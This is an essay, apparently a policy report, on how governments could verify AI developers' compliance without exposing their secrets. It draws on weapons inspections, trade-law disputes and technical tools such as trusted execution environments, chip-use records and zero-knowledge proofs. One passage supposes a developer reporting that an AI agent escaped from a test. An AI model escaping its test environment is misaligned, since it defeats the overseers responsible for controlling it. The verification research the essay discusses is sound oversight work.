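AI inspectors could borrow a lot from chemical weapons inspections. An inspector checking whether a cluster had exceeded a training limit wouldn't need to read the code on the screens, and the company could cover unrelated servers. But there is no agreed list of dangerous models, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has for chemicals, and no instrument that can detect one the way a machine can recognise sarin. Inspectors may eventually be able to use technical safeguards to answer some narrow questions about AI in a similar way, but they can't determine whether a model is safe by matching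 it against a library of known examples.

### China's rule on software flaws

Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required companies that provide software or network equipment in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Its stated purpose is to get flaws fixed and protect networks. It also bars people from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

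This information is dangerous because, until the maker releases a fix, anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to break into every computer that runs the product. Two days is rarely enough time to write and distribute a fix. The ministry also asks for the flaw's location in the code or a video demonstrating it, and its reporting form has an optional field for sample attack code.

In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. This is good evidence that the spy agency has a way to get the data, but it doesn't show what the agency did with it.

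Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the regulation had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and it is a frequent target of those groups. No public evidence links a particular attack to a particular report. The Chinese government denies sponsoring hacking and says China is a major victim of it.

An earlier reason for suspicion came in 2017, when the security company Recorded Future found that China's national database of software flaws, run by the Ministry of State Security, was slow to publish the flaws most useful to hackers. After the finding was published, the database's operators changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries, which made the delays harder to see. These flaws were already public elsewhere, so the study is stronger evidence about the ministry's habits than about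 the 2021 rule.

The rule has done some damage to cooperation. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the government. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code in advance to security companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the state. Chinese companies therefore got less help defending their customers.

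A disclosure rule can be much less useful to spies without losing its safety value. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets a short deadline, giving manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw, but it applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A spy agency would learn less from those than from flaws that nobody has used yet.

The closest parallel in AI is a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards, or on weaknesses in the defences around its weights. A regulator that received such a report before the developer had fixed the problems would be holding instructions for an attack. The same is true of reports on the software flaws that models like Claude Mythos Preview can find in large numbers. But most of what AI developers report contains no such instructions. A summary of test results or a count of unsupervised training changes may help a rival with planning, but it can't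 be used to break into a hospital's computers.

### The American request for chip data

In September 2021, during a worldwide shortage of computer chips, the US Department of Commerce asked companies throughout the supply chain what they made, how much stock they had, how long orders took, where the bottlenecks were and who their three biggest customers were for each product. The request also went to foreign manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Its stated purpose was to find the causes of the shortage and discourage hoarding.

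The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other tools if companies didn't answer. A company that depends on American equipment and customers would take such a warning seriously.

South Korea's trade minister complained to the American government that the questions were too broad and covered trade secrets. Chinese state media warned that Washington would use the answers against Chinese companies. American officials replied that they would protect confidential information. They let companies mark sensitive answers and submit them separately from a public version.

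TSMC and the South Korean companies answered but withheld data that would identify individual customers. The department still had enough information to report in January 2022 that the typical chip user's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. It said more than 150 organisations had responded.

In the one documented secondary use of the results, Raimondo cited them to press Congress for subsidies for American chip factories, which Congress passed that summer. A South Korean manufacturer might have disliked helping its American competitors get public money, but this is industrial policy, not surveillance of a rival state. In October 2022 the department imposed severe restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. No public evidence shows that it relied on the companies' answers to do so.

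The department's purposes did shift. In January 2024 it began another survey, of American companies' use of older types of chip, and said one aim was to reduce security risks from China. The two surveys were separate, so this doesn't prove that the first had a hidden purpose, but it shows how quickly a government may start asking similar questions about a rival.

The manufacturers left out some customer names, probably the most sensitive item on the form, and the department was still able to describe the shortage. An AI regulator who says that every field is essential should therefore have to explain why. The comparison is limited because this was a single request, mostly to companies in friendly countries, and nobody checked the answers. A laboratory concealing a dangerous model also has a much stronger reason to lie than a factory reporting how many chips it has in stock.

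### What went with trust, and what went with breakdown?

| | Iraq | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | China's flaw rule | US chip request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated purpose** | Disarmament after a war | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Ban chemical weapons | Get software flaws fixed | Understand a shortage |
| **Data collected** | Almost anything relevant to banned weapons | Nuclear material and sites | Listed chemicals, plants, stockpiles | Unrepaired flaws | Stocks, orders, customers |
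| **Recipient** | UN inspectors and the IAEA | IAEA; reports to its board | OPCW; some data to all members | Industry ministry, which shares it | Commerce Department |
| **Reciprocity** | None | Unequal by treaty | Equal by treaty | None | None |
| **Use restrictions** | Weak until the 1999 reforms | Duty of confidentiality | Detailed rules and managed access | Weak | Promise to protect confidential answers |
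| **Evidence of other uses** | Strong | Disputed in Iran | No major case known | Route to spy agency, misuse unproven | Case for subsidies |
| **Result** | Most weapons destroyed, then collapse and war | Lasting overall, broken in Iran | Stockpiles destroyed, some cheating | In force, less cooperation | Answers without some customer data |

When inspections broke down in Iraq and Iran, confidentiality was weak, and each government also faced an enemy that was openly trying to weaken or overthrow it, or to destroy the sites under inspection. Good written rules could do little about that threat. Iran's agreement with the IAEA had much better protections than Iraq's arrangement with UNSCOM, but it still broke down after a military attack.

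Iraq and Iran also had reason to doubt that openness would be rewarded. The UN had linked the end of Iraq's sanctions to disarmament, but according to the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that they would stay until Saddam was gone. In Iran's case, the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. A government might have the same doubt about disclosure by its AI laboratories if it expected chip restrictions to continue whatever they reported.

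Trust was greater where inspectors had a narrow question and the host could see how they were answering it, as with the chemical analysis and the sensor at the missile factory. Equal duties seem to have helped too. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and each side quietly tolerated this, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so it got nothing in return for being spied on. But equal duties weren't essential, because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have lived with unequal ones for decades.

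These five well-known cases, out of many, don't prove what causes trust. Friendlier conditions may have produced both the better rules and the better results. States were already losing interest in chemical weapons when they agreed to inspections, whereas their interest in AI is growing fast. Hostility could likewise have caused both the spying in Iraq and the collapse of the inspections, which might have failed even with honest technicians. A record with no known spying is also weaker evidence than it looks, since successful spying stays secret. The public learned about the antennas in Iraq only after the inspectors had left.

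## Can developers show that they are safe without exposing secrets?

Developers can show some facts about a training run, such as whether it was above a size limit, without exposing much else. They can't yet do this for safety in general, because nobody has reduced "safe" to a fact that an inspector or a machine can confirm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that proving a model stayed under a limit doesn't prove that the limit prevents the harm people worry about.

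Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. But Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable and that the aim should be to measure it and keep it small.

### What is filterability?

Filterability means being able to separate a compliance fact from collateral information, which is whatever else a report or inspection reveals. An inspector's promise to ignore collateral information doesn't count as a filter. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

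The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, and it has a good way to limit what those aircraft record. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the host can inspect the aircraft before take-off to make sure that it carries only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution, or it can supply its own aircraft. These safeguards don't control how the photographs are used, however. When the United States left the treaty in 2020, it accused Russia of using the photographs to help plan attacks on infrastructure.

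Nuclear warheads are a harder case. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), the usual measurements contain so much data that it is difficult to prove they hold no secrets. American laboratories developed "information barriers" that withhold the instrument's sensitive data from the inspector, but both sides have to trust the barrier. The paper proposes an instrument that never makes a digital record of the sensitive data. AI regulators could take the same approach, since it is easier to convince a developer that nobody collected a secret than that somebody collected it and protected it.

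### Seven ways to disclose less

| Method | What the checker learns | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking for less** | A few chosen facts | Everything else | The developer's honesty | Ready |
| **Reporting in bands** | A range | The exact figure | The developer's honesty | Ready |
| **Delayed or tiered release** | Details later, or only if a problem arises | Details while they are most sensitive | Whoever reads them early | Ready |
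| **Independent custodian** | Whether the developer complied | The underlying records | The custodian's staff and equipment | No international one for AI |
| **Managed access for evaluators** | The evaluators' findings | Weights, code, unrelated projects | The evaluators or secure hardware | In voluntary use; secure hardware in 1–4 years |
| **Hardware records of chip use** | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | The content of the work | Chips, sensors and the people who install them | Simple register in under a year; most other methods in 1–5 |
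| **Cryptographic proofs** | Whether a precise statement is true | The data behind it | The link between the proof and the real model | Research |

The time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, and cover both design and installation. The estimates assume that governments want to reduce AI risk as much as the United States wanted to prevent terrorism after 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They made the estimates in November 2024, and governments have not made an effort on that scale since, so most of the work probably remains to be done.

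### Asking for less, rounding and waiting

The simplest way to protect developers' secrets is not to require their disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that lawmakers shouldn't require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them. It notes that American food regulators employ many scientists and still can't afford to check a significant share of food labels, while government agencies have few AI experts, if any. Requiring answers that officials can't check harms both safety and secrecy, because dishonest companies can make things up while honest ones give away their secrets.

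If the exact figure isn't necessary, a range may be enough. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ operations could report "between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷". On the earlier assumptions about chip speed and a 60-day run, a rival would then estimate between 48,000 and 482,000 chips, instead of about 241,000. The legal threshold should be one end of a range, so that the regulator can tell whether the rule applies. An approximate figure can still reveal secrets, though. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which examines how AI research agents reveal private information, counts a claim as a partial leak even when some details are missing or slightly wrong.

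Delayed disclosure works well for information that quickly loses its value to a rival, such as a developer's plans for the next six months. But a regulator that needs early warning can't wait six months. As a compromise, the developer can write the full report now and give the regulator only its hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but if the developer hands over the report later, the regulator can check that nobody has changed it. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for North Korea, which would commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start and reveal it in stages. A hash can't show that the original report was true, so someone still has to inspect the nuclear sites or the data centre.

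Under tiered release, the checker sees more only when there is a reason. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the two sides agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure, ending with a finding of either technical error or malice. This matters because monitoring equipment breaks down, and the agreement will collapse if the checker treats every fault as a violation. If the checker accepts every excuse, though, the monitoring won't deter anyone.

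### Custodians and evaluators

Daley's independent custodian would be a technical secretariat run jointly by the United States and China. It would receive narrow records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the numbers didn't match, it could ask for managed access.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) studied past inspection arrangements and found that adversaries relied disproportionately on inspectors from institutions, which suggests that an institution's credibility matters. For now, they would still prioritize bilateral agreements in which governments oversee laboratories, while laying the groundwork for a multilateral body. A related summary by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (AMC, 2026) reports that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. AMC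 thinks AI monitoring should follow this pattern, with continuous remote checks on computing and site visits as a backstop.

A custodian puts many secrets in one place, which makes it an excellent target for spies. The hidden antennas in Iraq also showed that equipment can be compromised even when the leaders are trustworthy. Daley would therefore limit how long the custodian keeps data. Never giving the custodian the data would be safer still, and some of the hardware methods would make that possible.

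To assess a model's behaviour, evaluators need access to the model or to detailed evidence about it. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that voluntary arrangements can work, but most evaluators can't examine a model's weights. Tinfoil (2026) attributes this mainly to the laboratories' fear of leaks, and notes that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Tinfoil sells private computing services, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but the laboratories' fear is reasonable. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a laboratory that saw them in advance could train its model to pass.

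A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer where programs run out of sight of the machine's owner, could keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions secret. The two sides would approve the test program together, the developer would load the model and the evaluator would load the questions, and only the result would come out. This is a little like the covers and blinded instruments that chemical weapons inspectors use, but the evaluator wouldn't have to enter the developer's site. The environment could also confirm that the tested weights match those the company actually uses, which an ordinary test can't do.

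The basic technology is already on sale. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, list Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the cloud providers that offer confidential virtual machines. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing on a single chip, but a frontier model needs many chips working together. Scher and Thiergart also don't know whether current versions of the technology could resist attacks by a well-resourced state. China would also have to trust hardware designed by an American company, and it has little reason to.

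### Records of chip use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed account of how rival states could check each other's AI work. It covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A checker would need to establish four things:

- The declared models and outputs came from the work the developer described.
- The models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
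- The declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did.
- There are no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, and using several together would provide backup if one failed.

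| Layer | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips log traces of their own activity | The most complete view | Unsolved security problems; may need new chips |
| **Network taps** | Devices record data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Analog sensors** | Measurements such as power use show whether declared work adds up | Could fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
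| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff | Simple and familiar | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | States use their own spies and sensors | Needs no permission | Hard for anyone else to check |

Most of the verification layers that best protect secrets don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until there is substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews are available now, but, as with human inspectors, it is hard to filter secrets out of what they reveal.

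Scher and Thiergart also assess a device called a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside an AI chip. It would check that the chip was doing its declared work and could restrict the chip if it wasn't. They expect a full version in two to five years, and think engineers could design and test one simpler type in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The ability to restrict chips would worry a state whose chips had the device, because a rival might be able to use it to shut them down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

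A newer design keeps the records with the developer. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a fuller system:

1. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and sign them.
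2. The checker receives the signed hashes, while the developer stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the checker picks a random sample, and the developer has to load the matching records into a secure facility.
4. Computers supplied by each side repeat the work and compare results.
5. The facility releases an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

Random sampling makes this much less intrusive. If 1% of a million records were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and the other 999,700 records would stay closed. This assumes that the facility can recognise a false record. The developer also has to trust the facility not to leak, and the checker has to trust that the taps cover every cable. Detecting hidden data centres would require other methods.

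Rival states could develop this equipment together. Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the better areas of AI safety for rivals to research jointly. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. However, a partner could plant a hidden weakness in the shared equipment.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the data behind it. The developer can always prove a true statement this way but has almost no chance of proving a false one. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives examples from outside AI safety, such as a drug company that wants to prove a claim about a molecule to a possible partner without showing the molecule's structure.

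*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The developer first commits to a set of weights, much as it would lock in a report with a hash, then proves that they produce a stated score on a public set of text. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the computation, and learns nothing about the weights except that they produce that score.

A proof about committed weights doesn't show that customers are using those weights, or that the test measured anything important. The lack of a proof also doesn't show that a developer has broken a rule. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which covers proofs that a system meets a formal specification, notes that a negative outcome doesn't imply that the system fails to meet the specification.

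Proofs can also reveal information that developers want to keep secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that the model's architecture is public, but many frontier developers keep theirs secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what its system reveals, including the amount of hidden reasoning behind each answer, the dates of model updates and an upper limit on the model's size. AI companies' ordinary services already reveal some of this, but update dates would interest a rival that wanted to know how fast a laboratory was working.

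Cankaya's system would use zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they become viable". Research is active. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI without unrestricted access. But the workshop's call for papers listed basic questions as open, including how to make a secure system fail in a way people notice.

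### Measuring what leaks

Filterability is a useful standard only if someone can measure it. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He treats this as evidence that the method works on small problems, but says it doesn't establish filterability for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

Researchers measure leakage in several ways. *OreProof* (2026), a system for tracing minerals such as cobalt, measures the share of confidential facts that an outsider could infer from the public record. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, counts how many bits of information could get out, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

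Rowstron's experiment dealt with questions too vague for a cryptographic proof, such as whether a program does what its makers describe. Rowstron treated the code behind 21 computer science papers as secret and had an AI auditor read it in a trusted execution environment. The auditor checked five general properties for each paper and could answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". As a control, Rowstron also gave it the wrong code for some papers, and it correctly distinguished the matching code from the wrong code.

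Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits, which means a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a model's weights, but it could easily hold the size, dates and chip count of a training run to two significant figures, which are the facts a rival government would want most. The limit therefore protects a company from theft much better than it protects a country from surveillance. One version of the auditor is also less private because it relies on an outside company's more capable model, and that company sees some of the code.

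### A full report compared with a yes-or-no statement

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. It could send the regulator a full training report, or only a verified statement that the run used more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | Full report | Yes-or-no statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the reporting rule apply?** | Yes | Yes |
| **How big was the run?** | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ |
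| **How long did it take?** | 60 days | Hidden |
| **How many chips does that imply?** | About 241,000 | At least 48,000 if it took 60 days, or 16,000 if it took 180 |
| **How did the developer train the model?** | Design, methods and data | Hidden |
| **Can the model help someone make a weapon?** | Test results | No answer |
| **Could a thief copy the weights?** | Description of the defences | No answer |
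| **Do people supervise the model inside the company?** | Only if the form asks | No answer |

The yes-or-no statement reveals almost nothing a rival would want, but it covers only size, not safety. It works well as a trigger for further checks. The regulator could then ask a few narrow questions about test results and security, or send evaluators, without asking for the training method.

Too many narrow questions would still expose a developer's secrets. If the regulator knows that a run used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, five more well-chosen yes-or-no questions would reveal the number to within about 7%. An agreement therefore needs to limit the total number of questions, including those from other governments that might share their answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a mathematical model of AI systems questioning each other to reach a similar conclusion,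 that even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a lot. Breaking off the exchange can also reveal information.

Limiting what a statement says cannot stop a rival from combining it with other intelligence, and the statement's timing can reveal as much as its content. If satellite images had already suggested that the developer had 241,000 chips, a rival could calculate that they would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A statement issued as soon as the developer reached that threshold would then reveal roughly when the run began. Issuing all statements on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter, would hide the start date but delay the warning.

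To learn from incidents, developers need much more detail than any of these methods would normally release. After the Claude break-ins, other laboratories told only that an incident had occurred would not have known whether to check their network settings, their models or both.

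## Which tests could tell a safety purpose from a control purpose?

Trade tribunals have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a government restricts imports in the name of health or safety and its trading partners suspect it of protecting a local industry, a tribunal has to decide whether they are right without being able to observe the government's motives directly. Much of the method these tribunals use also works for AI disclosure.

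### How trade law looks for a disguised restriction

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 limits its members' freedom to ban imports or treat foreign goods worse than their own. Article XX lists exceptions, including one for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Its drafters expected abuse. In 1946 the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg warned that governments often misused health clauses for "indirect protection", according to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*. (The WTO is the World Trade Organization, which now administers the agreement.)

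The article therefore opens by barring governments from applying an exception in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a "disguised restriction on international trade". The legal scholar Lorand Bartels observes that this clause has decided a number of disputes.

A government that relies on the health exception must also show that its measure is necessary. Tribunals ask four questions:

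1. How important is the interest that the measure protects?
2. How much does the measure contribute to protecting it?
3. How much does the measure restrict trade?
4. Could the government reasonably use another measure that restricts trade less and protects just as well?

The complaining country has to name the alternative. The defending government can reply that the alternative is merely theoretical, costs too much, is technically too difficult, or provides less protection than the government has chosen. Because each government may choose its own level of protection, a critic of an AI disclosure rule can't propose a weak check and then treat a refusal as suspicious.

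An early case shows how the search for alternatives works. Thailand banned imported cigarettes while allowing sales of domestic ones, and defended the ban on health grounds. In 1990 a panel agreed that smoking was a serious danger and that governments could put health before trade. It still ruled against Thailand, partly because the government could have required all cigarette makers to disclose their ingredients and banned harmful ingredients. Disclosure was the milder alternative to a ban, and supporters of AI disclosure often describe it the same way.

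The WTO's later *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers technical rules such as labels and product tests. These rules may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, and national security counts as one. Officials checking a product may ask only for the information they need to assess compliance and set fees. They must keep information about foreign products as confidential as information about domestic ones. Governments should accept each other's test results whenever possible, if the tests are equally reliable. An AI agreement could copy several of these provisions almost word for word.

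### A sincere purpose and an unfair exemption

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new tyres, and waste tyres can catch fire or collect water where disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. The European Communities brought a case against the ban, arguing that Brazil could bury, store, burn or recycle its waste tyres instead.

In 2007 the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the organisation's dispute panels, rejected these alternatives because some had dangers of their own and recycling could deal with only a limited number of tyres. The Appellate Body accepted well-tested reasoning that the ban was necessary, although nobody had calculated how many waste tyres it would prevent.

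Brazil still lost, because it had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. Obeying the tribunal was not capricious, but it had nothing to do with controlling mosquitoes, and the exempt tyres added to the waste. The original panel had excused the exemption because few tyres came in under it. The appeal ruling overturned this, holding that the reason for an exemption must relate to the aim of the measure, however small the exemption's effect. Brazil's rule was therefore unfair, even though the Europeans no longer disputed by then that Brazil had adopted the ban to protect health.

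### Reading a rule's structure

Tribunals had already decided that they didn't need proof of a bad motive. In 1996 the WTO Appellate Body ruled on Japan's liquor taxes, which were much lower on shochu, a mostly Japanese spirit, than on competing imports such as whisky. It said a tribunal needn't sort through legislators' many reasons, because it can usually recognise protection from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure. A very large difference in tax could itself be evidence of protection.

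The case that most resembles AI disclosure concerned a United States rule that required many shops to label beef and pork with their origin, defined by where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Farmers and slaughterhouses had to track all three places for every animal, pass the information to their buyers and keep the records for a year.

Little of this information reached shoppers. They couldn't tell from a label such as "Product of the US, Mexico" what had happened in each country, and companies could even put a mixed label on purely American meat if they had processed it on the same day as other meat. Restaurants, small shops and processed foods were exempt, but farmers had to keep records for the exempt meat too, because they couldn't know where an animal would end up. The cheapest way to comply was to use only American animals.

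In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that a US law requiring country-of-origin labels on meat discriminated against Canadian and Mexican livestock. The law required producers to supply far more information than reached consumers, partly because of its exemptions, and nothing in the evidence explained the difference. The equivalent in AI would be requiring developers to report their training methods to a safety office that never uses them.

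Canada and Mexico also sought, but didn't get, a finding that the law's true aim was to protect American farmers. They quoted legislators, and Canada pointed out that most of the law's supporters were producers rather than consumers. The panel found the legislators' statements unhelpful, partly because a parliament may have more than one aim. Under the appeal ruling, a tribunal can start from a government's stated aim but isn't bound by it. The tribunals accepted the official aim of informing consumers and ruled against the law because of how it worked.

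The United States then changed the labels but lost again in 2015. The exemptions again counted against it, according to the WTO's short summary of the case, *US* (2021). Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork in December 2015.

Mavroidis and Saggi (2014), in *What is not so Cool about US–COOL Regulations?*, argue that the Appellate Body could not and should not have reached the first ruling on the information available. Examining a rule's structure avoids the problem of motive but still requires good evidence about what the rule does.

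WTO tribunals' method is more useful for AI than the tribunals themselves, because a government could not rely on the WTO to strike down a foreign AI disclosure rule. The treaty on technical barriers covers products, whereas many AI obligations concern training and services. The United States has also blocked the appointment of new appeal judges for six years, most recently for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Countries still bring cases, and on 24 November members considered a Brazilian complaint about American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But the loser can appeal to a body that has no judges, which usually keeps the ruling from taking effect.

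### Eight tests for AI disclosure

Most of these tests adapt the reasoning in the trade cases. Those on reciprocity, recipients and use restrictions draw more on the history of weapons inspections, because trade disputes over goods such as tyres rarely involve a risk of espionage.

| Test | Expected under the safety rationale | Expected under the control rationale | Evidence needed | Innocent explanation for a bad result |
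|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fit between data and hazard** | Each answer helps someone prevent a specific harm | Many answers help a rival and no safety official uses them | The form, and a record of who uses each answer | Officials don't yet know which facts matter |
| **Reciprocity** | The state shares the same kind of information | It demands information and gives none | The agreement, and the reports each side sends | It has no frontier developers, or has more to lose from leaks |
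| **Independence of the recipient** | No rival government can direct the recipient | The recipient also works on intelligence or export controls | Appointments, funding, legal powers over its files | Only that agency has the experts |
| **Use restrictions** | Binding limits that cover security agencies | Free sharing, or limits that officials can waive | The law, access logs, penalties for misuse | Officials need to warn others quickly |
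| **Exemptions** | They follow the level of danger | They follow nationality or alliance | A list of who is exempt, and who else supervises them | Another body already checks the same dangers |
| **Who falls under the threshold** | Equally dangerous models, wherever they come from | Mostly rivals' models | Models just above and below the line, earlier drafts | Only a few countries have frontier developers |
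| **What follows a report** | Fixes and warnings, whatever the developer's nationality | Sanctions on rivals and little safety work | Several years of reports and responses | The regulator has no milder power abroad |
| **A less revealing proof** | The state accepts one that works equally well | It insists on seeing more | A tested alternative, and the state's reply | The state doubts the technology or can't afford it |

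### What the rule asks for

An auditor can test whether the data fit the hazard by going through the form line by line and asking which official uses each answer and what harm it helps prevent. A missing question can be more suspicious than an unnecessary one, because careless drafters often ask for too much, but a government worried about biological weapons is unlikely to demand a chip count and forget to ask for the results of biological tests.

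A new disclosure rule should get some time to prove useful. The tyre ruling recognised that some health measures can take years to show results, and an AI regulator may not know which facts predict accidents until it has seen a few. This excuse gets weaker if officials still haven't used the information after five years.

In the last test in the table, the alternative must meet the same conditions as in trade law. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and the developer offers to prove it with sealed equipment that both sides have tested. If the regulator insists on reading the training code instead, it should have to explain what else it needs the code for. If the regulator wants to know whether the model can help someone make a weapon, a proof of the run's size is no substitute, and refusing that proof is not evidence of the regulator's purpose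 either way.

Many of the best technical alternatives aren't ready, so a government may have good reasons to doubt them. What it does after refusing them is better evidence of its purpose than the refusal itself. A government that only wants to know whether developers are complying has a strong reason to fund a trial of the equipment, because developers would cooperate more readily if it worked.

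### Who has to report

The tyre case suggests testing any exemption by asking whether the reason for it has anything to do with the danger. An exemption for small models that can't do much harm passes, but one for developers in allied countries fails, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if it came from an ally. A treaty with the ally would explain the exemption without making it any safer, as Brazil found with Mercosur.

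Military exemptions are harder to judge because a government has good reasons to keep its army's models away from a civilian regulator. The exemption is less worrying if another body checks those models for the same dangers.

A threshold can favour a country without naming it, much as Japan's low tax on shochu did. The most useful evidence comes from models close to the threshold. If two models are equally dangerous and only the foreign one is caught, the drafters should have to explain why they chose that threshold. Earlier drafts can also help, since a threshold raised just after a domestic company had crossed the old one would be hard to justify on safety grounds. But a threshold that favours domestic companies is weak evidence on its own. In the meat case, Canada argued that the United States had left out products that faced little foreign competition, and the panel replied that exceptions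 often have practical reasons.

To pass the reciprocity test, a state must give foreign governments the same kind of reports on its own developers that it collects on theirs. Treating all companies equally, as trade law requires, is not enough. A state can require the same form from every developer and learn a great deal about foreign laboratories while foreign governments learn nothing about its own. A state without frontier developers has almost nothing to share, so failing the test is weak evidence about its purpose.

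### What happens to the reports

To judge a recipient's independence, it helps to know who appoints its director, who pays its staff, who can order it to hand over its files and, given the experience in Iraq, who repairs its equipment. Its name and official status are weak evidence. No domestic regulator is fully independent of its own government, so the best comparison is usually with another agency in the same country. A government that sends reports to its trade ministry despite having an equally capable safety office should have to explain why.

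A use restriction requires more than confidentiality. A law can forbid officials to publish a report but still let them pass it to an intelligence service. A serious restriction lists the permitted uses, binds the security agencies and gives developers a way to complain. Governments reasonably want an exception for emergencies, but a narrow one would let officials warn others about a danger without sharing the rest of the report.

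To judge a government's response to a report, an investigator needs to compare similar cases. Suppose a domestic developer and a rival country's developer both report that an AI agent escaped from a test. If the government asks the domestic developer to fix the fault but cuts the foreign one off from advanced chips, the difference supports the control rationale. A single pair of cases is weak evidence, because the foreign company may have refused to cooperate. Twenty pairs would be much stronger evidence, but collecting them could take years, and governments would have to publish their responses.

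### How the evidence adds up

Several tests together can show whether a disclosure mandate is meant for safety or control, though no single test can. The standard way to combine their results is Bayes' rule, which gives a result more weight the more likely it is under one explanation than the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 disclosure rules, half with a safety purpose and half with a control purpose. In this example, governments refuse an equally good but less revealing proof for 20% of the safety rules and 70% of the control rules, and they exempt themselves from 50% of the safety rules and 80% of the control rules.

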